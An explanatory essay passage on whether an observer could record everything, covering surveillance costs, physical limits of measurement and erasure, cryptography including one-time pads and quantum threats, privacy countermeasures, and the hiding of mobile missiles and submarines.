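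Human reviewers are the other large expense. If the software passed on just one minute of video per person per day, reviewing the resulting 8 billion minutes would occupy nearly 17 million officers working eight-hour shifts without a break. Bostrom mentions an alternative where software sends each suspicious clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, who vote on whether it needs investigation. At the same rate, everyone on Earth would have to watch other people's clips for 100 minutes a day. The software would have to flag much less video, and since true targets are rare, most of what it flagged would probably still be false alarms.

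### A cup of tea

A 250 ml cup of tea contains about 8.4 × 10²⁴ molecules, nearly all of them water. Suppose an observer records each molecule's position and velocity at one instant, using 100 bits per molecule. Locating a molecule to within its own width takes about 28 bits in each of three directions, or 84 bits, which leaves 16 bits for a crude record of its velocity.

The snapshot comes to 8.4 × 10²⁶ bits, or about 10²⁶ bytes, roughly 3,300 times the data in the year of video of all humanity. At $27.50 a terabyte, storing it would cost $2.9 quadrillion, or about 24 years of the world's economic output.

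A better encoding would shrink the snapshot, but water's entropy implies that even the most compact one possible would need about 12 bits per molecule. The snapshot would still be about 400 times the size of the year of video.

The snapshot of the tea would also be hard to store in a better memory. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) cites an estimate that a molecular memory could store a bit in about ten atoms, or 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. The year of video would fit into 50 cubic centimetres, a fifth of the cup, but the snapshot would fill about 170 litres, roughly a bathtub. At 100 bits per molecule, each three-atom water molecule would take a thousand atoms of memory to describe, and about 120 even with the most compact description. An observer who tried to record the microstate of everything nearby would soon run out of matter for the memory.

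### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Physics also sets a minimum energy for clearing memory, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. A memory cell can hold either 0 or 1. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, reduces two possible states to one and so lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. At temperature T, the cell must therefore give off heat of at least

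E = kT ln 2.

Erasing one bit of information at 300 kelvin (27 °C) takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This limit doesn't apply to storing a bit, but any observer with finite memory must eventually erase old records to make room for new ones. Sandberg notes that reversible computers, which calculate without erasing, could in principle avoid using this energy. Even they would need energy to correct errors and sense the world.

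For the tea, the minimum is

8.4 × 10²⁶ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 2.4 million joules,

or 2.4 megajoules, which a 2-kilowatt kettle uses in 20 minutes. For the year of video, the minimum is only about 720 joules, less than half a second of the same kettle. Real hard drives use vastly more, so Landauer's limit is not what makes either record expensive.

Measuring the tea is much harder. To locate a molecule with light to within the molecule's own width, about 0.3 nanometres, an observer needs a wavelength about that short, which means X-rays. Each photon carries about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, so one photon per molecule would require 5.5 billion joules. That is more than 2,000 times Landauer's minimum for the snapshot and thousands of times the energy needed to boil the tea dry. Water absorbs most X-rays of this kind within a fraction of a millimetre, so they would destroy the outer layers of tea without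 reaching the middle.

The observer would also have to work fast. At room temperature, a water molecule can move its own width in about half a trillionth of a second. Photons that arrived later would show a different arrangement. Following the tea for one second would take about two trillion snapshots, each as large as the first.

No known instrument comes close to observing everything, but one ordinary photograph can show who drank the tea, and a thermometer can show whether it was hot.

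### Owners, laws and errors

A government with enough money could build the cameras and still lack much of what it wanted to know, because rivals hold many of the records it would need. Even if China and the United States each filmed everything their own citizens did, neither would know nearly everything about the world. Bostrom considers a state that refuses to join a global system, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, and compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates. His answer is global governance strong enough to compel such a state to join, which would be harder to establish than a camera network.

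Similar conflicts arise within countries. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* mentions American cities that have promised not to help federal officers enforce immigration law. If these cities join the Flock network, they sign up with a contractor that cooperates with those officers.

In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a phone's location history. The essay on American cameras therefore goes too far when it argues that the law restricts the US government very little because the Constitution does not protect data that people share with a bank, phone company or email provider. But a law limits an observer only if someone enforces it, and the essay also describes how American intelligence officials used a law about records "relevant" to an investigation to collect phone records in bulk, with secret court approval.

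Equipment also breaks. If 8 billion tags lasted five years each, the operators would have to replace 4.4 million of them every day. If 1% were broken or out of battery at any time, 80 million people would be unwatched.

Some records that do arrive will be wrong. If a camera's clock is ten minutes fast, people who passed a junction ten minutes before an accident will appear to have been there when it happened. According to 404 Media's article on Ellison, weapon detectors in American schools have mistaken notebooks for weapons and missed real ones. A second, independent record might expose such errors.

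Finally, the observer has to decide what to examine. There are about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ pairs among 8 billion people. Asking a model one question about each pair, at 1,000 tokens a question and 10 cents per million tokens, would cost $3.2 quadrillion. The observer could save nearly all of this by asking only about people who were in the same place at the same time, but would then miss two conspirators who never met and left messages for each other under a bench.

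### Cheaper, partial and later

One reply to the resource objection is that costs fall. Sandberg's estimate for molecular memory suggests that physics allows far cheaper storage, at least for video. But Kretzschmar paid $18 a terabyte in 2018 and $12.50 in 2024, a fall of only about 6% a year, and the price then more than doubled to $27.50. If it started falling again at the earlier rate, it would take about 17 years to reach $10.

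Nobody knows when storage prices will start falling again. Tom's Hardware's *Seagate CCO says storage price hikes are ‘the new normal’* quotes the executive as saying of the shortage, "It's hard to tell if it will last forever". *Hard Drive Shortage 2026*, from the drive seller PC Server and Parts, cites a Morgan Stanley model in which the shortage lasts through 2028. Storage could still become very cheap over several decades. But a forecast that cuts the total cost of surveillance to a tenth each year assumes that everything else the system needs will get cheaper as fast as machine analysis.

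Another reply is that an observer rarely needs complete coverage. Bostrom suggests tagging only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". Even at $440 each, tagging a million people would cost only $440 million a year. This works if the compilers of the list know whom to suspect, but it doesn't cover people who have given no cause for concern.

An observer can also save money by keeping less data about each person. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day produces about 100 kilobytes of text. Storing a transcript of everything that all 8 billion people said in a year would take about 290,000 terabytes and cost around $8 million at November 2026 retail prices. The microphones and transcription would cost far more, but storage would no longer be an obstacle. A transcript would have been enough to show what the two people on the 1950 walk said, but not whether one of them was crying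 or slipped the other an envelope.

The last reply is that an observer can record now and analyse later. This is already partly true. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) notes that people can now ask a model questions about footage in ordinary language and get answers. An investigator could therefore search old recordings for something nobody was looking for at the time, and better software may find things that today's software misses. Stored encrypted messages might also become readable if someone later breaks the encryption.

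Waiting also costs money, because drives wear out. Kretzschmar replaces one or two of his ten or so drives each year so that he almost never has one older than five years. On that schedule, replacing the drives in an archive of ten years of everyone's video would cost about $1.7 trillion a year at the retail price of November 2026. Most observers would therefore delete part of the archive, and they would have to choose which part before they knew what anyone would ask.

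## Can someone who expects to be watched still keep a secret?

People who know that an observer may be recording them can take countermeasures, which are actions meant to stop a trace from arising or to stop someone from recording or understanding it. Each countermeasure breaks one of the steps an observer needs to recover a hidden fact. Suppose someone wants to give a friend an address that nobody else should learn.

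| Countermeasure | What it prevents | Example | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave no trace | The trace arises | Never write the address down | A microphone, if they say it aloud |
| Block the trace | A sensor captures it | Write the note under a cover | A sensor of another kind |
| Bury it in noise | A sensor captures it clearly | Send the note among fifty false ones | A clue that marks the real note |
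| Make it unreadable | The reasoner decodes it | Write the note in cipher | The key |
| Destroy it | The record reaches the reasoner | Burn the note | A copy |

A good cipher is unusual because it works even if the observer has a perfect copy of the note.

### A message that no reasoning can read

The one-time pad is a cipher that adds random digits to a message. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the PIN 1485. When they last met, they each took a copy of a random four-digit key, 7306. Alice now adds the key to the PIN one digit at a time and drops any tens, so 5 + 6 gives 1.

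| PIN | 1 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 7 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Ciphertext | 8 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Bob receives 8781, subtracts the key in the same way and gets 1485.

An observer who intercepts 8781 can try every key. The key 7306 gives 1485, the key 7843 gives 1948, and every other key gives a different PIN. After 10,000 attempts, the observer has a list of all 10,000 possible PINs and no reason to prefer any of them.

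Let M be the message and C the ciphertext. For any PIN m and any ciphertext c, exactly one key turns m into c. All the keys are equally likely, so

P(C = c | M = m) = 1/10,000

whatever m is. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the ciphertext then leaves the probability of every PIN where it was:

P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m).

The uncertainty about the message is therefore the same before and after, and

I(M;C) = H(M) − H(M|C) = 0.

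By the data processing inequality, nobody can learn anything about the PIN from the ciphertext alone, not even the unlimited reasoner. An observer who already suspected that the PIN was 1948, because many people use a year of birth, will suspect it exactly as strongly after seeing the ciphertext.

The proof requires a random key that Alice and Bob keep secret and use only once. If Alice later sends the PIN 1948 with the same key, the ciphertext is 8244. An observer can subtract this from the earlier ciphertext, 8781, digit by digit, which cancels the key and leaves 0547, the difference between the two PINs. This reduces the number of possible PIN pairs from 100 million to 10,000, and an observer who learns one PIN can work out the other.

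The key must also be as long as the message. Claude Shannon proved that no cipher can hide a message this completely with a key that contains less uncertainty than the message. Encrypting a year of the continuous video described earlier would take 3.9 terabytes of random key per person, and someone would have to deliver it in secret. The pad also does not hide that Alice wrote to Bob, when she wrote, or how long the message was.

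### A lock that time could open

Most encryption uses a short key many times over. A common length is 128 bits, which allows 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need

3.4 × 10³⁸ / 10¹⁸ = 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds

to try them all. That is about 10¹³ years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average the machine would find the key halfway through, which hardly helps.

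Unlike the one-time pad, this kind of cipher gives the observer enough information to recover the message. Because English is predictable, each eight-bit character provides roughly seven bits of information for ruling out wrong keys. After about twenty characters, usually only one key produces sensible English. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would find that key, but the search takes too much work for anyone else.

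The estimate of 10¹³ years assumes that no method is faster than trying keys. Cryptographers have looked hard for one and found none that makes the best modern ciphers practical to break, but nobody has proved that none exists.

### Quantum computers and stored messages

In theory, a faster method exists for another part of the system, the step in which two people agree on a key. People who have never met usually do this with public-key cryptography. In RSA, the oldest widely used kind, Bob publishes a number that is the product of two large primes, and only someone who knows the primes can read what people send him. No known method lets an ordinary computer factor a 2,048-bit number in a useful time. A large enough quantum computer could do it quickly with an algorithm that Peter Shor found in 1994. The algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative.

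Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are prone to errors, so engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that breaking either kind of cryptography would take one thousand to a few thousand logical qubits, or hundreds of thousands to millions of physical ones. For 2,048-bit RSA, it lists one estimate of about 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours.

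Recent estimates are much lower. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days for the same task, using qubits designed to suppress one kind of error. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that about half a million superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. The researchers withheld the design of this attack and published a proof that they had it, but in June 2026 others openly published a design needing similar resources.

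Part of the fall in the number of qubits needed comes from assuming better hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies* makes this point about Pinnacle, a design that needs fewer than 100,000 qubits to break RSA. Pinnacle would run for nearly a month and require each qubit to connect to ten others, whereas the half-million-qubit machine needs only four connections per qubit, all in a flat layout.

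Nobody is known to have built a machine that can do any of this, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*, a report on a November 2026 congressional briefing. The US standards agency NIST issued three replacements in August 2024. They are based on mathematical problems that no published quantum method can solve quickly, but, as with older ciphers, nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

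Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) sets out the American timetable. Sensitive federal systems must use quantum-resistant methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. NIST will discourage the vulnerable public-key methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish by 2029, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era*. One consultant it quotes thinks several large organizations are doing more "quantum signalling" than real work.

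The delay matters because an observer can copy encrypted messages now and read them once a suitable quantum computer exists, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". Suppose a hospital sends a medical file in 2026 that should stay private for 40 years, and someone copies it on the way. If the hospital changes its encryption in 2030 and the quantum computer appears in 2040, the change protects files sent after 2030, but the 2026 copy becomes readable 26 years too early.

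Quantum computers threaten the 128-bit key itself much less. The best general quantum search takes about the square root of the number of possible keys, or roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁹ steps, done one after another. At a million steps a second, that would take nearly half a million years. Using a million such machines would cut that time only a thousandfold, and anyone still worried can use a 256-bit key. A quantum computer doesn't help at all in breaking a one-time pad.

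### Keys carried by single photons

Quantum key distribution lets two people create a shared random key over an optical link. Alice sends Bob single photons and encodes a 0 or a 1 in each, using one of two settings she picks at random. Bob measures each photon with a setting he also picks at random. They then publicly announce their settings, but not the bits, and keep the bits for which their settings matched.

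Under the no-cloning theorem, an eavesdropper cannot copy the photons and has to measure them without knowing Alice's settings. Half of those measurements use the wrong setting, which disturbs the photon and makes Bob's bit random. If the eavesdropper measures every photon, about a quarter of the bits that Alice and Bob keep will disagree. If they then compare 50 of those bits, which they discard afterward, the chance of finding no errors is 0.75⁵⁰, or less than one in a million. Real links also produce errors without an eavesdropper, so Alice and Bob assume that eavesdropping caused every error and shorten the key to compensate.

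Such a key, used with a one-time pad, would keep a message secret from an observer with any amount of computing power. But Alice and Bob must already share a short secret or have some other way to verify each other's identity, because an impostor between them could otherwise agree a separate key with each. Distance also limits the method, since about 1% of photons survive 100 km of good optical fibre and one in ten billion survives 500 km. Ordinary amplifiers cannot help because they would have to copy the photons.

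The proof also assumes that the eavesdropper attacks only the link. Aaronson writes that any such protocol is only as good as its assumptions, one of which is that the attacker won't break into your house with an axe.

### Where the secret is in plain form

Alice has to know the PIN to encrypt it, and Bob has to see it to use it, so at both ends it exists unencrypted on paper, on a screen or in someone's memory. If a camera behind Alice's chair sees the PIN before she encrypts it, a one-time pad protects it no better than the weakest cipher. The pad also gives the observer two more targets, because Alice and Bob each have a copy of the key in their house, and either copy is enough to read the message.

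With encryption, people still have to protect only the two ends of a message's route. A message from Sydney to London passes through many companies' equipment, and without encryption, a leak anywhere along the way would expose it. Encryption therefore helps a lot today, when most rooms have no hidden camera, but it would help much less if most rooms had sensors.

A reader of *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* claimed that all security has only ever been "security through obscurity", since every system has a weakness that nobody has found yet and a password is just hidden information. A password is hidden information, but a one-time pad has no undiscovered weakness in its mathematics, so Alice can publish the whole method and hide only the key. The claim better describes the buildings, devices and people around the cipher.

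People are often the hardest part to secure. If ten people know a secret and each independently has a 5% chance of giving it away in a year, the secret has a 60% chance of lasting one year and less than a 1% chance of lasting ten.

An observer may also notice that someone is hiding something. Suppose one person in a thousand leaves their phone at home on a given evening. Knowing that someone did so gives about ten bits of information about who they might be, even though the phone recorded nothing. Leaving a phone at home to keep a meeting secret can therefore help reveal the meeting.

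Using a countermeasure is only a weak clue that someone has a secret if many people do the same for innocent reasons. An observer can hardly pick out 100 conspirators who switch off their phones if 100,000 other people do so too. Encryption was once a sign of having something to hide, but ordinary websites and messaging apps now use it, so an observer can learn almost nothing about a sender from the fact that a message is encrypted.

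### Shielding

One of Aaronson's readers asked about data in a perfectly opaque room that gives off only random heat. A real room can come close for some traces. Radio waves fade inside metal, and the depth at which their strength falls to about 37% is

δ = √(ρ / (π f μ)),

where ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the frequency and μ is its magnetic permeability. For aluminium and 5-gigahertz Wi-Fi, δ is 1.2 thousandths of a millimetre. Ordinary kitchen foil is about fourteen times thicker, so it weakens the signal at least a millionfold, though in practice most of what escapes goes through gaps around doors and cables.

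At one cycle per second, roughly the rate of a heartbeat, δ is 8 cm, so the same foil would hardly affect the heart's magnetic field. An observer outside would need a sensor very close to the wall to detect the field, but occupants who block one trace still can't assume they have blocked the others.

The occupants' body heat has to escape eventually, or the room would overheat. Two people at rest give off about 200 watts. Spread over 60 square metres of wall, this would warm the outer surface by a few tenths of a degree, which a good thermal camera might detect on a cool, still night. The observer could learn that the room was occupied, but not what was said, and the occupants could disguise even their presence by leaving a heater on when they were out.

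### Noise and deletion

Noise can destroy information before it reaches the recording. Shannon showed that a channel of bandwidth B, in which the signal has power S and random noise has power N, can carry at most

B log₂(1 + S/N)

bits a second. Speech at 150 words a minute contains roughly 15 bits of uncertainty a second if English has one bit per character. Suppose a microphone picks up a band of 3,000 hertz and the noise reaching it is 1,000 times as powerful as the speech. The recording then contains at most 4.3 bits a second about what people said, less than a third of what the observer needs for a full transcript. No later improvement in software can make up the difference.

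But the people talking have to hear each other, so the noise must be much louder at the microphone than at their ears, and they may not know where the microphone is. The noise must also be unpredictable, because an observer can subtract a well-known song. If it all comes from one loudspeaker, an observer with two microphones can use one recording to cancel much of the noise in the other, much as Baule and McFee did with two coils when they measured the heart's magnetic field. And if a camera can see their lips, the observer could lip-read despite the noise.

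Deleting a file keeps it secret only if every copy is deleted. Encryption makes this easier. Someone who has stored ten years of encrypted files in five places can make them all unreadable by destroying one short key, provided nobody has copied it. The files then stay secret as long as nobody breaks the cipher.

### Disguised writing

Two readers of *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* suggested ways to stop software from recognizing an author by their writing, though neither offered a test. One reader adds phrases and sentence structures unlike their usual ones, with a different personality for each website, and admits that this leads to poor spelling and grammar. The other proposed asking a language model to paraphrase the text, so that it would show the model's style instead of the writer's.

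If a model knows nothing about an author beyond the text, paraphrasing that text can remove information about the author but cannot add any. But a faithful paraphrase keeps the subject matter, including any jobs, places and interests the writer mentions, and the experiments on author identification and account matching relied heavily on such clues. To remove them, a writer would have to change what the text says.

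A paraphrasing service also has a readable copy of the original, perhaps alongside the writer's name and payment details. Running a model on the writer's own computer avoids that problem. Deliberate misspellings might make two accounts harder to link, but a consistently odd style makes the writer recognizable within each account.

### Vaporizing the room

In an online discussion about whether a future artificial intelligence could reconstruct the past, one participant suggested an extreme way to protect a secret: write it in a sealed room, turn the room into plasma (a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons), and let the plasma cool by radiating its heat to the night sky. The information needed to reconstruct the writing would leave the Earth as infrared light, which nobody could ever catch.

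The physics is sound as far as it goes, since escaping radiation does take information with it. Turning a kilogram of ordinary solid material into plasma takes roughly 100 million joules, so a room of ten tonnes would need about 10¹² joules, the energy of a quarter of a kiloton of TNT. The page alone would need only 500,000 joules, which a 2-kilowatt kettle uses in about four minutes. The heat would not all leave at once, however. On average, only about a tenth of the infrared that the Earth's surface emits passes straight through the atmosphere. Air and clouds absorb the rest and send the energy on later.

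The participant who started the discussion replied that such methods deal only with small parts of the universe, so an observer with enough data from elsewhere might fill in the gaps. This objection is serious because blowing up the room would leave other evidence and prompt investigators to ask why someone had done it. The writer knew the secret before entering the room and, if they survive, will still know it afterwards. They may also have written it because of a letter that is still in a drawer.

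Burning a page protects its words from an observer who arrives later and has only the ash. Vaporizing the page would add protection only against someone who could gather nearly all of the ash, smoke and heat from a fire. Neither method helps if a camera recorded the page first.

### Hiding missiles and submarines

Governments have been hiding things from expert observers for decades. A state that fears a nuclear attack puts some of its missiles on trucks or submarines and keeps them moving, so that enough survive to strike back. Its rivals try to find them. The evidence on how well this hiding works is incomplete because both sides keep their best methods secret, but it covers long, well-funded efforts.

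Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was making nuclear forces much harder to hide and protect. Their summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. Thick concrete is therefore a poor substitute for concealment. Lieber and Press say that better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and data processing are weakening concealment too. The American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and they think it would do better now.

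Their main example was a map showing how much of North Korea's road network various sensors could watch. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, found the analysis impressive but pointed to a footnote in which they concede that the results do not carry over directly to Russia or China. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, while China is about 80 times as large and Russia about 140 times.

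Optical cameras on satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have for about 30% of all hours over land, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024) in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. Fetter and Sankaran checked the weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four would have been visible at once for only 64 hours in 2021, or 0.7% of the year. That is close to the 0.8% expected if each base independently had a 30% chance of being visible.

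Radar works at night and through cloud, but coverage is expensive. In 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 radar satellites that would cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. The system could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution 20% to 40% of the time. Raising that share to 75% would have taken 88 satellites at about $1 billion each, or 300 satellites for a resolution of 10 cm.

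Companies now build small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, and Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. But each small satellite surveys only about a hundredth as much ground as a large one. Matching the search rate of the 88 large satellites would take about 8,800 small ones, costing $44 billion to $88 billion before launch. Small satellites make it much cheaper to watch a few known roads, because that mainly requires having a satellite overhead. But on this rough estimate, searching a whole country with them would cost at least half as much as with the large ones, and perhaps just as much.

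Mobility makes gaps in coverage costly for the searcher. If a launcher moves at speed v and nobody sees it for a time t, it could be anywhere in an area of up to

π(vt)².

A truck travelling at 60 km an hour that goes unseen for seven minutes could be anywhere in an area of about 150 square kilometres. After seventy minutes, the area grows to about 15,000 square kilometres. Roads, rivers and hills reduce these figures considerably, so a large truck is hard to hide in a small country with few roads.

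Decoys make the searcher's job harder. If each of 50 launchers has nine convincing copies, the searcher must either examine 500 objects closely or attack all of them. But to be convincing, the copies must match the real launcher in every trace the searcher records. A painted balloon might fool a camera but not a radar or a ground-vibration sensor, so every new kind of sensor makes a good decoy more expensive.

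Submarines have more room, and one travelling at 5 knots could be anywhere in 155,000 square kilometres of sea after a day, an area larger than Greece. At that speed and a depth of 100 metres, it makes no detectable waves, although some people have suggested that radar satellites could track submarines by the waves they raise. Fetter and Sankaran say that a shallow, fast submarine makes waves 10 to 20 cm high, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine is easier to find when it leaves port, just as two people planning a secret talk are easier to observe before they reach an empty field.

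The strongest criticism of Lieber and Press concerned submarines. In a 2018 letter to a physicists' newsletter, Saperstein, of Wayne State University, wrote that their article did not establish any significant threat to missile submarines. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), an exchange that includes a reply from Lieber and Press, contains the same objection about American submarines. Lieber and Press answered Saperstein that at times during the Cold War the United States had trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. That shows a fleet can be far less hidden than its owners hope. But as Ludvik points out, old data can show only past vulnerability, and secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing how vulnerable submarines are now.

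In the same set of letters, two other physicists, Carr and MacDonald, objected that Lieber and Press had listed only the searchers' improvements. They said hiders could use a wider variety of vehicles, jam networks of sensors or attack satellites. Answering such a list requires comparing costs, which neither side did. Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures can work and concluded that rich countries could hide their weapons more easily than poor ones. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on North Korea's weapons, was less sure that poverty would decide the matter. In Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017), he said that North Korea would have its own countermeasures to any American technology, and that the sheer amount of data was a problem for the searchers. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats mobile missiles and the search for them as two systems that evolve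 in response to each other.

Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, writes that artificial intelligence already helps analysts find concealed and moving targets. Experts disagree about whether it could be equally good at producing false targets. Press adds that even the sceptics accept that commanders will be less sure their forces are hidden. A hider rarely finds out whether the hiding worked, and may have to pay for extra protection even if the searcher has seen nothing.

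More recent claims go further. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* (June 2026) says that radar and optical satellites combined with artificial intelligence can watch the whole world almost constantly and in near real time. A forum post, *AI and ISR*, relays the view that a moderate number of radar satellites could watch most of the places where mobile missiles are likely to be, nearly all the time. Both claims are about coverage, but a satellite can photograph a forest every few minutes without revealing which of the trucks under the trees contains a missile, or whether there is one in a nearby tunnel.

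A state planning a disarming strike also has an unusually demanding goal. Press notes that missing even a few weapons could be catastrophic. If the state has an independent 97% chance of finding each of 50 launchers, its chance of finding them all is only 22%. To have a 90% chance of finding all 50, it would need a 99.8% chance of finding each one. The calculation would change if every launcher shared a flaw, such as a distinctive radio signal, because discovering that flaw could expose them all at once.

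Whether hiding something costs less than finding it therefore depends on the case. Watching a small country's roads has become much cheaper, and a poor state with a few large launchers probably has to spend more each year to keep them hidden. In the open ocean, the published evidence still favours submarines over those searching for them. Private individuals have no defence budget or ocean to hide in. They can encrypt information, but they can't hide physical objects that way. Their observers may also have an easier task than a general does. A thief with hundreds of stolen cards, for example, needs only one customer to be careless with a PIN.
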